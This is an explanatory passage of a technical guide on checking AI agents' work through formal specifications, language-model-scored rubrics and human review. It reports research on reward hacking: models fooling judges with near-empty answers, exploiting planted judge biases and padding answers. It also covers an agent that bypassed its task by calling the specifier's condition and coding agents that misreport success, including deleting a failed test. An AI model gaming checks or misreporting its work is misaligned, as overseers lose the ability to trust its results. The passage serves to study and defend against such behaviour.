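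A formula can also pass non-vacuously and still omit an important requirement. *What Causes a System to Satisfy a Specification?* (Chockler, Halpern and Kupferman) describes coverage, a test that changes the system instead of the formula. A part of the system is covered if changing it makes the specification fail. Suppose a request is followed by two grants. Removing either one leaves the other, so "every request is eventually granted" still holds and neither grant is covered. The lack of coverage may mean that the specification should have required the number of grants to match the number of requests. At the refund desk, the same test would show that "every granted request is eventually paid" allows the agent to pay twice.

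### Contracts that rule out too little

Replacing parts of a formula reveals conditions that never applied. Some contracts are weak because of how they are written, regardless of how the system behaves.

A contract can be vacuous because nothing satisfies its precondition. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats a contract as the statement "if the precondition holds, the postcondition holds", which is true of every input and output when the precondition is false. Writing `requires false` obviously has this effect, but so can two reasonable conditions that contradict each other. For example, one line might require a request to be undecided before payment, and another might require the agent to have granted it. A proof that the payment program meets the contract would then succeed whatever the program did. A run-time monitor would block every payment, so people would notice the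 fault on the first day.

A contract's postcondition can also allow any output, as `ensures true` does. A less obvious example is a refund postcondition that requires the decision to be "grant, refuse or none", since those are the only values the field can hold.

Assumptions about the environment carry a similar risk. Under a contract, the agent might have to make payments only while the payment processor is working. If the test for "working" is wrong and always returns false, the agent never has to pay anyone. ContrAgent tests whether each assumption can hold, and reports broken assumptions separately from the agent's violations.

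The hardest fault to notice is an implication where the author meant an equivalence. A Dafny program was supposed to return the elements that two arrays have in common, without duplicates. One postcondition ruled out duplicates, and the other was essentially:

```dafny
ensures forall x :: x in result ==> (x in a[..] && x in b[..])
```

This requires every element of the result to be in both arrays, but it doesn't require the result to include every element the arrays share. An empty list therefore satisfies the contract for any input. Lahiri reports that expert reviewers had labelled this specification "strong". Changing `==>` to `<==>`, which means "if and only if", fixes it.

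Huang and colleagues found the same fault in the reference specification for a program that searches a list for a name. The specification required a matching item to exist whenever the program answered "found", but put no condition on "not found", so a program that always answered "not found" would have satisfied it.

### Testing a specification

A specification can be tested before any program exists, using example inputs and their correct outputs. Lahiri defines two measures for this, soundness and completeness. A specification is sound for a set of tests if it accepts every correct input-output pair. It is complete if it rejects every pair whose output has been replaced with a wrong one. In practice, completeness is measured as the share of wrong outputs the specification rejects. An unsound specification causes false rejects, and an incomplete one causes false accepts.

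Suppose the two arrays contain 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4, so the correct output is [2, 3]. Both versions of the specification accept it, so both are sound on this test. Four wrong outputs separate them:

| Wrong output | With `==>` | With `<==>` |
|---|---|---|
| [2, 3, 5] | Rejects | Rejects |
| [2, 2, 3] | Rejects | Rejects |
| [2] | Accepts | Rejects |
| [ ] | Accepts | Rejects |
| Completeness | 50% | 100% |

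The score depends on the choice of wrong outputs. With only the first two rows, the faulty specification would also have scored 100%. The wrong outputs should include an empty output, unless that is the correct answer.

Some papers swap the meanings of "sound" and "complete". In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) call a specification complete if it accepts every intended output and sound if it accepts nothing else. A reader comparing scores should check which definition applies.

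Another approach is to alter the program and check whether it still meets the specification. *MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025) describes a tool that makes 40 kinds of alteration, such as changing `<` to `<=`, deleting a statement or swapping two variables. Thirty of these come from tools for other languages, and the other 10 are derived from corrections in real Dafny projects. The tool makes one change at a time and runs Dafny's verifier on each altered program, or mutant. If a mutant still passes, either the specification is weak or the change did not affect the program's behavior.

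The researchers ran the tool on 794 programs and produced 118,458 mutants. On average, a program's specification caught 82% of its usable mutants, but 30,459 mutants passed. To find out why, they examined 284 of these from 24 randomly chosen files, which took one person eight hours. They traced 77 to five weak specifications and judged 157 to be harmless changes. The other 50 were inconclusive.

All five weak specifications failed to require an essential part of the result:

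- Three programs compared two arrays. Two had to return the elements common to both, and the third had to return those found only in the first. All three specifications accepted an empty list.
- One program had to insert a value into a search tree. Its specification required a valid tree afterwards but didn't require the value to be in it, so a program that left the tree unchanged would have passed.
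- One program had to add up the common divisors of two numbers. Its specification didn't detect a sum that left some of them out.

The example above is one of the common-elements programs. Five weak specifications in 24 files is a high rate for code that had already passed formal verification, although four of the five came from programs that language models had generated for an earlier study.

### Training models to write stronger specifications

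A verifier alone gives a poor training signal to language models that write specifications, because the easiest way to pass is to write a specification that requires nothing. Huang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models to add specifications to existing Dafny programs, and designed the reward to discourage such empty specifications.

Each program was first run on sample inputs, and its real outputs were replaced with wrong ones that a good specification should reject. One program returned the largest number in an array, or −1 if the array was empty. For the array [3, 1, 4, 1, 5], the wrong outputs were 14, 100 and 3, and for an empty array the wrong output was 99. One specification applied only to non-empty arrays and required the output to be at least as large as every element, so it rejected only the 3. Its precondition was too strong because it excluded empty arrays,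 and its postcondition was too weak because it allowed outputs that weren't in the array.

A model's output scored 0.05 if it contained usable code, another 0.15 if the code compiled, and 0.30 more if Dafny verified it. The remaining 0.50 depended on the share of wrong outputs the specification rejected. Without a further rule, `ensures true` could have scored 0.50, while a serious attempt that compiled but failed verification scored 0.20. Trivial specifications therefore received zero, as did any output that altered the original program.

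Given eight attempts at each of 232 longer programs from a separate source, the largest model produced a verified specification for 16.8% of them, up from 11.2% before this training. The share of wrong outputs rejected rose from 21.4% to 27.0%, so most wrong outputs still got through.

The researchers also trained a smaller model without the reward for verification. Its specifications rejected more wrong outputs than those from the full method, but Dafny could verify fewer of them than before training. The reward therefore needs both parts.

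### Passes that verify nothing

*TLA+-Bench* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could turn plain-English descriptions into specifications in TLA+, a language for describing concurrent and distributed systems. A model checker then explored every reachable state and tested the properties named in a reference file. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, none of which is among the strongest models of December 2026, each attempted 100 specifications, and 30 of the 300 passed.

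Of the 30 passes, only 12 were meaningful and 18 were vacuous. Nine of the vacuous passes described a system that never left its initial state, so nothing could go wrong. In the other nine, the checker tested only a type invariant, such as a rule that a counter must hold a number. The share counted as correct is 10.0% with the vacuous passes and 4.0% without them.

The researchers had already excluded 46 of the 146 candidate specifications because each had only one reachable state, so any model would have passed it.

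They also report a stricter figure of 1.7%, which is harder to interpret. To test whether an invariant mattered, they replaced it with "true" and ran the checker again, counting the pass as meaningful only if the new run failed. But a system can't violate "true", so the new run could fail only if another part of the specification used the same invariant. This replacement weakens the requirement, whereas vacuity detection always strengthens it. The 12 passes that involved only properties over time also counted as failures, because the test didn't apply to them. The 4.0% figure is better evidence of how many passes were meaningful.

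### When two agents check each other

A company might ask one agent to write a specification and another to write the program, hoping that a successful proof means both understood the request. *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (Maji, 2026) tested this approach on the numerical eligibility rules of clinical trials, such as limits on age or weight. One model wrote the rules as a Dafny condition, another wrote a program to decide whether a patient was eligible, and Dafny tried to prove that the condition and the program always gave the same answer.

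When both agents received the same list of facts, already extracted from the trial document, the proof succeeded at the first attempt for 50 of 52 documents. This shows little about whether the agents understood the documents, because both would have received any mistake in the list. The specifications also caught every planted fault, so that test did not reveal the problem.

Maji then had each agent read the original text separately. The implementer received the names and types of the specifier's variables but not its limits. Using GPT-4.1-mini in both roles, the proof succeeded for 59.3% of the documents that could be compared. The rate was 78.6% for documents with one to three conditions and only 15.4% for those with eight or more. Some disagreement was built into the design, because Maji instructed the specifier to read the text literally and the implementer to interpret its clinical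 intent. With newer models, GPT-5.6-luna as specifier and GPT-5.4-mini as implementer, the success rate was 34.4%.

An audit for programs that avoided the task found one. The implementer, GPT-4.1-nano, had noted in a comment that it found no numerical limits in the text. Its program called the specifier's condition and returned its result. The proof was bound to succeed because it compared the condition with itself. Removing this case lowered the agreement rate for that pair of models from 14.3% to 13.2%.

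The audit searched only for a direct call by name, so it would have missed a better-disguised shortcut. Some languages can prevent such a direct call. Dafny, for example, lets a programmer mark a condition as "ghost", which makes it available to the verifier but not to the running program.

A separate test found a specification whose conditions no patient could meet. Dafny had verified it because a program that rejects every patient conforms to such a specification. If a company's formal refund policy contained a similar contradiction, an agent that refused every request would pass verification.

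### Does a proof settle correctness?

Proof is useful because it covers inputs nobody thought to test. *P³* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the goal of having models write programs together with machine-checked proofs as software that is "correct by construction". If the checker accepts the proof, the program meets its specification on every permitted input, which even a thousand passing tests can't establish. A reviewer also doesn't have to trust the model that wrote the program.

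Dai and colleagues reply that formalising a request "only relocates the trust problem", because someone still has to show that the specification matches what the user wanted. They cite an evaluation of contracts that GPT-5 wrote for short Python tasks, in which only 39.5% of the contracts that accepted the correct program also rejected every faulty version. Amaral and colleagues cite a study that found 16 faults in three formally verified distributed systems, some of them caused by wrong or incomplete specifications. *P³* addresses the same concern in its benchmark by checking that each specification accepts the original software's behaviour and rejects altered versions, and by using a language model to look for trivial specifications.

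The reply is right, but moving the problem can make it much smaller. The payment rules in the refund contract take up a few lines, and a manager can read them once and apply them to every payment. Checking thousands of payment records instead would take far longer and would have to be repeated every day. The gain is smaller for the refund policy itself, because even a formal version of "customers may return faulty goods" needs someone to decide what counts as faulty, which a proof can't do.

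A proof also depends on its assumptions about the outside world. SOTERIA's proofs assume that each tool behaves as its contract describes. If the payment tool reports success when the bank has rejected the transfer, the proof is still valid even though the customer hasn't been paid. So SOTERIA's monitor also checks each tool's results against the tool's postcondition and stops the run if they don't match.

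Asking a model for several specifications and keeping the most common one doesn't reliably solve the problem either. In an example from Dai and colleagues, a program must find the last place where a list decreases, or return −1 if there is none. In 30 attempts, the most common wrong specification appeared eight times and the correct one five times. The wrong one accepted −1 for any list, so a program that always returned −1 would have passed.

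Their alternative has the model write the specification separately in two artificial languages, built so that the same idea needs a different structure in each. A program accepts the result only if it can prove the two versions equivalent. On two sets of programming tasks, the accepted specifications that allowed all the correct outputs rejected 98.6% and 96.2% of faulty programs, compared with 92.8% and 78.3% for the strongest competing method. Both versions can still contain the same misunderstanding of the request, because the same model writes them.

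Like Sion and April, Lahiri leaves the final judgement of a specification to people, and describes a tool that makes it easier. When a request could mean several things, the tool shows the user an example for which the possible programs give different outputs, and the user says whether the output shown is correct. In a study of 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84%. For the refund policy, a useful example would be a customer who bought a coat 31 days ago and received it 29 days ago. Whoever is responsible for the policy can say, without reading the contract, whether that customer gets a refund.

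## Rubrics scored by a language model

To check whether the refund agent's refusal letters explain its decisions, the company can write a rubric and have a language model judge each letter against it. The model answers yes or no to each criterion, and a formula combines the answers into a score. Either the model's answers or the formula can allow a letter that explains nothing to pass.

### From verdicts to a score

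Every criterion has a weight, which is positive for something the work should contain and negative for a fault. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, give the formula behind HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations for which physicians wrote the rubrics:

score = Σ wⱼvⱼ ÷ P

Here wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, vⱼ is 1 if the judge finds that the criterion describes the work and 0 otherwise, and P is the sum of the positive weights. Each fault that the judge finds lowers the score.

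Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, instead give credit for every fault the work avoids. If N is the total size of the negative weights, their formula is

score = (positive weight earned + negative weight avoided) ÷ (P + N)

A rubric for refusal letters might give 4 points for naming the policy clause, 4 for stating the fact that makes the clause apply to the request, 2 for saying how to appeal, and −5 for a false statement.

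| Letter | Subtracting faults | Crediting avoided faults |
|---|---|---|
| Clause and fact, nothing false, no appeal | 8/10 = 80% | 13/15 = 87% |
| Clause, fact and appeal, with a false statement | 5/10 = 50% | 10/15 = 67% |
| Blank | 0/10 = 0% | 5/15 = 33% |

The second score equals (P × the first score + N) ÷ (P + N), so both formulas rank letters about the same request in the same order. Training that only compares answers to the same request would have the same result with either formula. The choice matters when there is a fixed pass mark, because a blank letter scores N ÷ (P + N) under the second formula. If the rubric listed six faults at 5 points each, a blank letter would score 75%. Mahmoud and colleagues scored one model's HealthBench answers both ways and got 0.212 by subtracting faults and 0.474 by crediting their absence.

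### Credit for saying nothing

Subtracting points for faults doesn't help if the rubric counts the absence of a fault as a merit. If "makes no false claim" had a weight of +5 in the example, a blank letter would score 5/15 under either formula.

Judges are often instructed to give credit for a prohibition whenever the answer doesn't contain the forbidden thing. The prompt in *CoCA* (2026) gives "Apples are red" as an example of an answer that satisfies the criterion "Does not mention strawberries". The prompts in *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) and *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) include the same rule. This is the right way to read the criterion, so the remedy has to be in the rubric. *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark of legal tasks, words each prohibition as a fault and deducts points only when the answer contains that fault.

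As a further safeguard, the company could require each letter to reach the pass mark, name a clause and state a fact about the purchase. A blank letter would then fail however many faults it avoids. A program should first confirm that each of the 80 refusals has a letter.

### Blank and constant answers that judges accept

Some judges accept answers with no content even when the criterion demands it. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered this when a training run collapsed. The judge checked whether the model's response to a question matched the correct answer, which the judge was given. The model learned to write only openings of fewer than 30 tokens (words or parts of words), such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", and the judge kept accepting them.

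The researchers then gave ten near-empty responses to a range of judges. On one set of questions from many subjects, the judges accepted these shares:

| Judge | A single blank space | "Thought process:" | Worst of the ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 76.8% | 73.0% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 49.7% | 67.0% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4o | 9.4% | 28.9% | 28.9% |
| o1 | 0.3% | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.0% | 0.5% | 4.1% |

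The two strongest judges did well here but worse on another dataset, where o1 accepted "Thought process:" 10.8% of the time and Claude accepted a blank space 3.9% of the time. All five judges are old by December 2026 standards, so the figures don't measure how often today's best models make this mistake.

Asking the judge to reason first, or taking a majority vote of several verdicts, did not reliably help, but changing the judge's training did. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled these fragments as wrong and added them to the training data for their judges. The retrained judges accepted almost none of the ten responses and still agreed closely with human verdicts on ordinary answers. A company that can't retrain its judge can use a program to reject blank letters before they reach it.

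A constant answer can also be long. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and scientific questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Late in training, the answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every scientific answer ran to the length limit. A length check would pass such answers. The refund desk agent would be doing the equivalent if it sent the same polished letter to all 80 customers.

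### A training judge against a panel

Mahmoud and colleagues measured how often a model under training gets credit it doesn't deserve. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on rubrics for medical and scientific questions. GPT-4o-mini scored its answers in some runs, and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B did so in others. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 later applied the same rubrics to the same answers, but training did not use the panel's verdicts.

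Every 25 training steps, the researchers listed the criteria that the training judge had newly credited and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three panel members rejected.

| Subject | Weak judge, GPT-4o-mini | Strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | Stayed between 15% and 21% |
| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, the panel judged about two-thirds of the model's new passes to be wrong. The training judge's scores kept rising, while the panel's levelled off. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed much the same increase in wrong credit, so the problem was not limited to small models.

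HealthBench, which had its own rubrics and a different judge, gave similar results. With the weak judge, the model's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277. With the strong judge, it reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316.

The panel can be wrong too. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared it with medical and scientific experts on other answers, each member scored about 80 out of 100 on a measure that weights passes and fails equally. The strong training judge also scored about 80, and the weak one about 75. The two judges therefore differed by only about 5 points in agreement with experts, but they differed greatly in how much the model could exploit them. Each condition had only one training run, so chance could explain some of that difference.

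Plesner and colleagues trained models with up to 12 judges and found that the judge that agreed best with leading models, used as reference judges, did not always produce the best-trained model. On HealthBench, a model trained with GPT-OSS-20B as the judge scored 0.37 and one trained with Grok 4.20 scored 0.46, although GPT-OSS-20B had agreed better with the reference judges. A model trained with Gemma 4 26B scored 0.45, and grading cost $0.45 per 1,000 tasks, compared with $133.20 for Claude Opus 4.6. Training with a very weak judge could leave a model worse than it was before.

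These results are about training, which depends on how the judge ranks several answers to the same question. A judge that scores every answer too high by the same amount can still rank them correctly. But a company that uses the judge to accept refund letters relies on each verdict, and a judge that is good enough for training may still accept letters it should reject.

### Three ways judges give undeserved credit

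Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 verdicts in which the training judge gave credit and the whole panel refused it. Language models described and sorted the errors:

| Error | Share | How it might happen with a refund letter |
|---|---|---|
| The judge accepts part of a requirement as the whole | 36.0% | The criterion asks for the clause and the fact, but the letter gives only the clause |
| The judge treats something unstated as stated | 34.6% | The letter says "outside our policy", and the judge infers that the deadline had passed |
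| The judge accepts a loose match | 29.4% | The criterion asks for the return deadline, but the letter gives the warranty period |

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the three kinds occurred in nearly the same proportions for both, and those proportions barely changed during training. A drafter who uses a better judge should therefore expect fewer errors, but of the same three kinds.

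Telling the judge to be strict isn't enough. The judges' instructions already required every part of a criterion to hold, yet partial credit was the most common error. They also made an exception for lists that begin with "such as", "for example" or "including", where one item was enough, so a letter could satisfy "gives the reasons, including the clause and the delivery date" without mentioning the date.

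Judges can also favour features that have nothing to do with the criteria. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately created such biases so that they would know what the model was exploiting. They added 0.5 to an answer's score if it contained a chosen feature: certain words, a blessing, praise of the answer itself or a particular format. They tried each of the four features on two sets of tasks, and the model learned to exploit the feature in six of the eight combinations.

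Some biases took much longer to find than others. On instruction-following tasks, the model began exploiting the favoured words at about step 116 and self-praise at about step 478. Early in training, successful answers were slightly more likely to contain the favoured words and less likely to contain self-praise. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model finds a bias sooner when ordinary good work already tends to trigger it.

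The model's answers got worse as it learned to exploit the bias. The untrained model scored 42.8 on HealthBench. Training without an added bias raised the score to 47.4, but training with the bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. Because the researchers chose the size of the bonus, the experiment shows what effect such a bias can have, but not how strong the bias is in ordinary judges.

### When the rubric is at fault

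A judge can apply a rubric correctly and still prefer worse work. Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers from the medical model trained with the strong judge against answers from the base model it was trained from. The panel's three models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the base model's answers on 78.4% when asked for an overall assessment without it.

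The ratings made without the rubric suggest why. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The average answer grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778.

In these rubrics, 90.2% of the weight was for including things such as facts, disclaimers and formatting, and only 8.6% was for avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of weight earned rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first group and fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%, for the second. Safety disclaimers rose the most, from 25.6% to 60.4%, probably because a model can add the same sentence to every answer.

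HealthBench's rubrics put more weight on avoiding faults (22.5%), and overall quality fell less there, by 0.24 points compared with 1.02. This fits the explanation that missing penalties encouraged padding, but the evidence is only a correlation, because nobody retrained the model with more penalties to see whether the problem went away.

A rubric needs to check for both required content and faults. If it checks only for required content, an agent can do well by adding more and more material. An agent can also score points by writing nothing if the rubric gives credit for avoiding faults.

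### Writing criteria that are harder to pass

Each criterion should make one claim. If a letter must name the clause and state the fact, these should be two criteria, so that the judge can't give credit for both when the letter does only one. Each criterion should also say exactly what counts as meeting it. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a rubric that asked only whether an answer named the capital of France. An answer that named Paris but placed it in Asia got full marks.

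The judge should copy the sentence that satisfies the criterion, and a program should confirm that the sentence appears in the letter. This guards against credit for things the letter never says. Asking only for an explanation is weaker, since the judges in the study by Mahmoud and colleagues had to explain every verdict and still made these errors. A genuine quotation can also be irrelevant, so where possible the program should compare the quotation's contents with the company's records.

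Faults should have explicit penalties, and the pass mark should be too high to reach with a required item missing. In the example with weights of 4, 4 and 2, a letter that leaves out the appeal can score 80%, so the pass mark must be higher. The penalties must also be large enough to make a faulty letter fail. At a pass mark of 85%, an otherwise complete letter with a false statement would pass with a 1-point penalty but fail with a 2-point penalty.

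It is simpler to require a yes on every essential criterion and a no on every serious fault. *Not All Criteria Matter* applies the same strictness within a criterion, by telling the judge to give no credit for partial satisfaction. This strictness leads to more false rejects. If the judge wrongly fails a sound letter 3% of the time on each of four criteria, and these errors are independent, about 11% of sound letters will be rejected.

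Consider this weak criterion for the refund agent's letters:

> The letter clearly explains the decision and does not mislead the customer.

It makes two claims, and a blank letter satisfies the second. A lenient judge might also accept this letter:

> Thank you for your request. We have reviewed it carefully under our refund policy, and this letter explains our decision in full.

The letter mentions the decision and the policy, praises its own explanation and gives no reason. The company could replace the criterion with four:

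| Criterion | Required answer | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The letter names the policy clause that rules out the refund | Yes | The judge copies the sentence, and a program compares the clause with the decision record |
| The letter states the fact about this purchase that brings it under the clause | Yes | The judge copies the sentence, and a program compares any date or amount with the order record |
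| The letter tells the customer how to appeal | Yes | The judge copies the sentence |
| The letter says something about the purchase or the policy that the records don't support | No | The judge copies any such statement |

The vague letter fails the first three. A letter that passes might say:

> We cannot refund your coat because clause 6 allows returns only within 30 days of delivery. We delivered it on 2 March and received your request on 12 April. If either date is wrong, you can reply to this letter and we will look again.

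The new criteria don't measure whether the letter is clear, so human reviewers should judge that on a sample.

### Changing the rubric during training

Training an agent repeatedly on the same criteria gives it time to find shortcuts. Rubric Dropout makes this harder by leaving out a random part of the rubric at each training step. It scores all answers to the same prompt on the same remaining criteria, so their scores are comparable.

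Yang and colleagues judged the results with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which cost about 20 times as much as the training judge. Without dropout, the largest model's score on hard HealthBench questions peaked at 31.2% and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. The averages for the last third of training were:

| Test, largest model | Stronger judge's score, no dropout | Stronger judge's score, about half dropped | Gap between the judges, no dropout | Gap between the judges, about half dropped |
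|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, hard questions | 28.2% | 30.1% | 40.3 points | 38.4 points |
| ResearchQA, scientific questions | 50.4% | 57.4% | 37.2 points | 29.5 points |

Across model sizes, the largest gains were 3 points on HealthBench and 7 on ResearchQA. Peak scores were similar with and without dropout, so dropout mainly slowed the later decline. Dropping 30% to 50% of the criteria worked best, and dropping 60% did slightly worse than dropping none. Even with dropout, the training judge gave far more credit than the stronger judge did.

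Duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria cover the same requirement and each independently has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only 12.5% of the time. Dropping them as a group raises this to 50%, and doing so improved the results further.

Dropout makes a rubric harder to exploit during training, but it doesn't help when a company uses the rubric only to accept finished work, because leaving out half the criteria would leave half the requirements unchecked.

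### Attacking the rubric before using it

RubricArmor tries to repair the rubric. One language model writes an answer that gets full marks despite a serious defect, and another confirms that the defect is real. A third revises the rubric. The revision stands only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewing model finds that the other valid criteria are intact. The process repeats for up to seven rounds.

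The researchers tested whether the finished rubrics gave the better of two answers the higher score. RubricArmor's rubrics did so 77.09% of the time, compared with 73.97% for the best competing method and 70.11% for rubrics that a model wrote directly. When the attacker only described possible defects without writing an answer, the rate fell to 71.69%, so most of the gain depended on having a concrete bad answer. On one benchmark, the average rubric grew only from 4.36 criteria to 4.66.

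Models trained with these rubrics had the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, and they kept their advantage when the evaluation corrected for length and style. This is encouraging but indirect evidence that they hack the reward less. Choosing the better of two answers is easier than deciding whether a single answer is acceptable, so the 77% figure is weak evidence about the false-accept rate.

### Rubrics for impossible tasks

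*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests rubrics on 169 questions that the supplied evidence cannot answer. For each one, a model writes a rubric, an attacker writes an answer to maximise the score, and a judge scores it alongside an honest answer. Another model then checks the attacker's answer against a prepared list of claims that the evidence does and doesn't allow. An attack succeeds if the answer breaks these limits and scores at least as well as the honest one.

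In one task, the answer had to be a single figure for the probability that the drug ivermectin prevents COVID-19, but the evidence included no prevention trials. Under the rubric, an answer of "0.0%" scored 100 out of 100, as if a lack of trials meant the drug had no effect. The honest answer, that the evidence provided no figure, scored 36.

On the main set of 150 tasks, attacks succeeded against 8% to 26% of rubrics, depending on which of 11 models wrote the rubrics. On 45 tasks chosen for their difficulty, the range was 36% to 98%. Adding a sentence that told the model to reward faithful use of the evidence lowered the rate for all three models tested, but only to 22%, 36% and 49%.

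None of the 45 attacks succeeded against rubrics based directly on the prepared limits, but the final check used the same limits, which weakens this result. The measured attack success rate also depended heavily on which model did that check. With the same rubrics, answers and scores, it was 33.3%, 66.7% or 75.6% across three models. The benchmark shows that generated rubrics can reward false answers, but its percentages are not reliable estimates of how often they do.

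Detailed criteria sometimes helped the attacker. Attacks succeeded 64% of the time against a generic rubric that required only a decisive, well-cited answer, and they succeeded more often against rubrics written by seven of the 11 models. Qin and colleagues suggest that an attacker can learn which unsupported claim to make from a criterion such as "state the threshold".

A rubric that a determined attacker can beat may still be useful for choosing among ordinary attempts. In a small test without an attacker, a model wrote five answers to each of 18 difficult questions without seeing the rubric. For 13 of the questions, at least one answer was honest, and choosing by the rubric yielded an honest answer every time. None of the answers to the other five questions was honest.

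The refund rubric has the same weakness. If the records don't show when a parcel arrived, requiring the delivery date encourages the agent to invent one. A letter should also pass the second criterion if it names the missing fact and the records confirm that it is missing. Without that check, an agent could pass by claiming that every file was incomplete.

### Combining a judge with a fixed check

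A company can rely less on the judge by adding a fixed check, a program that applies the same rule every time. For the letters, the check could compare the clause and dates with the records, while the judge decides whether the clause and dates amount to an explanation. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that requiring work to pass both can't give a higher false-accept rate than using the fixed check alone.

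Take any fixed collection of defective letters. A letter gets through only if it passes both checks, so every defective letter that gets through has also passed the fixed check. Adding the judge can remove letters from that group but can't add any. The total number of defective letters is the same, so

α(both) ≤ α(fixed check)

Now take a collection of sound letters. Every letter that the fixed check refuses is still refused, and the judge may refuse others. Therefore

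β(both) ≥ β(fixed check)

The proof assumes nothing about the judge's accuracy. If either check is enough to accept a letter, both inequalities reverse. The table shows the possible results for one pair of checks:

| Rule | Defective letters passed, out of 100 | Sound letters refused, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed check alone | 30 | 4 |
| Judge alone | 20 | 10 |
| Both must pass | 0 to 20 | 10 to 14 |
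| Either is enough | 30 to 50 | 0 to 4 |

The exact numbers depend on how much the two checks' mistakes overlap. If the judge passes every defective letter that the fixed check passes, requiring both catches no more defective letters than the fixed check alone.

The rule also limits the damage from text that manipulates the judge. A letter might contain an instruction for the judge to approve it, but it would still have to pass the fixed check. Averaging the two results would remove this protection, because a high score from the judge could make up for a failed comparison with the records.

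The proof covers a single decision on each letter, not a process that lets the agent try again. Suppose the agent's first letter is sound, but the judge wrongly rejects it. The agent then rewrites the letter and adds a false statement that neither check detects. The company sends the rewritten letter, though with the fixed check alone it would have sent the sound one. To limit this risk, the company can allow only a few retries and have a person handle letters that the judge keeps rejecting.

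## Human review of a sample

People have to determine whether the refund agent decided real requests with unclear facts correctly and whether customers would understand its letters, because a judge and a fixed check leave both questions unanswered. Few companies can afford to have someone read all 200 cases every day, so reviewers read a sample and use it to estimate how much of the rest is wrong.

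### What people find in work that passed

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has twice compared test results with people's judgement of the same code. In the larger study, *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 patches that AI agents had written for SWE-bench tasks, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches by human developers that the projects had merged, and were not told which patches came from an AI.

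The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so METR treated 68% as a perfect score and scaled the other results to match. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Some of those patches didn't fix the reported problem, some broke other code, and others worked but were verbose or didn't follow the project's standards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more patches from it that passed without doing what they were mainly meant to do.

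The agents had one attempt each and no chance to respond to comments, which human developers usually get. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so today's models may do better. The 68% figure also means that reviewers refused nearly a third of the patches that their own projects had once accepted. Standards may have changed since then, but human reviewers clearly reject some good patches too.

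METR's smaller study, *Research update towards reconciling slowdown with time horizons* (2025), gave 18 tasks from two large projects to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent passed the projects' tests, which it never saw, 38% of the time. METR staff then reviewed 15 of its patches and judged none ready to merge, including the four that had passed the tests.

| Fault | Patches that failed the tests (11) | Patches that passed the tests (4) |
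|---|---|---|
| The main function is missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| The agent wrote too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation is missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of quality | 64% | 50% |

Outside the main function, patches that passed had about as many faults as patches that failed. Four patches are too few to establish this, but it makes sense, since the tests checked only that function. The reviewers estimated that passing patches needed another 26 minutes of work on average.

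Reading how the agent worked can also reveal a correct result that it reached the wrong way. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) audited 3,810 passing runs from five benchmarks. They call a pass unearned if the run doesn't show the ability the task was meant to test. One language model read each run and gave a verdict, a second tried to overturn it, and another settled any disagreement.

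GPT-5.6 Sol had an unearned pass on 70% of the tasks it passed in SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark related to SWE-bench, compared with 4% for GPT-6 Astra. The runs differed in their access to the internet and to the code's history, so the models may not account for the whole gap. Unearned passes don't always involve cheating. For the older GPT-5.1 Codex, 31 of 104 tasks had unearned passes, but the judges found deliberate exploitation in only two. In another benchmark, an agent wrote seven working tests but put them in a new file, although the task required an existing one.

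Agents also misreport their work in ordinary use. For *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), the research group Transluce used one language model to review about 8,600 real coding sessions and a second to challenge every finding the first had rated severe. Severe misreporting of success appeared in 1.8% of the sessions from a public dataset but in 0.1% of Transluce's own, so the study's headline figure of about 2% describes the public sessions. In one public session, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported that it had converted the tests.

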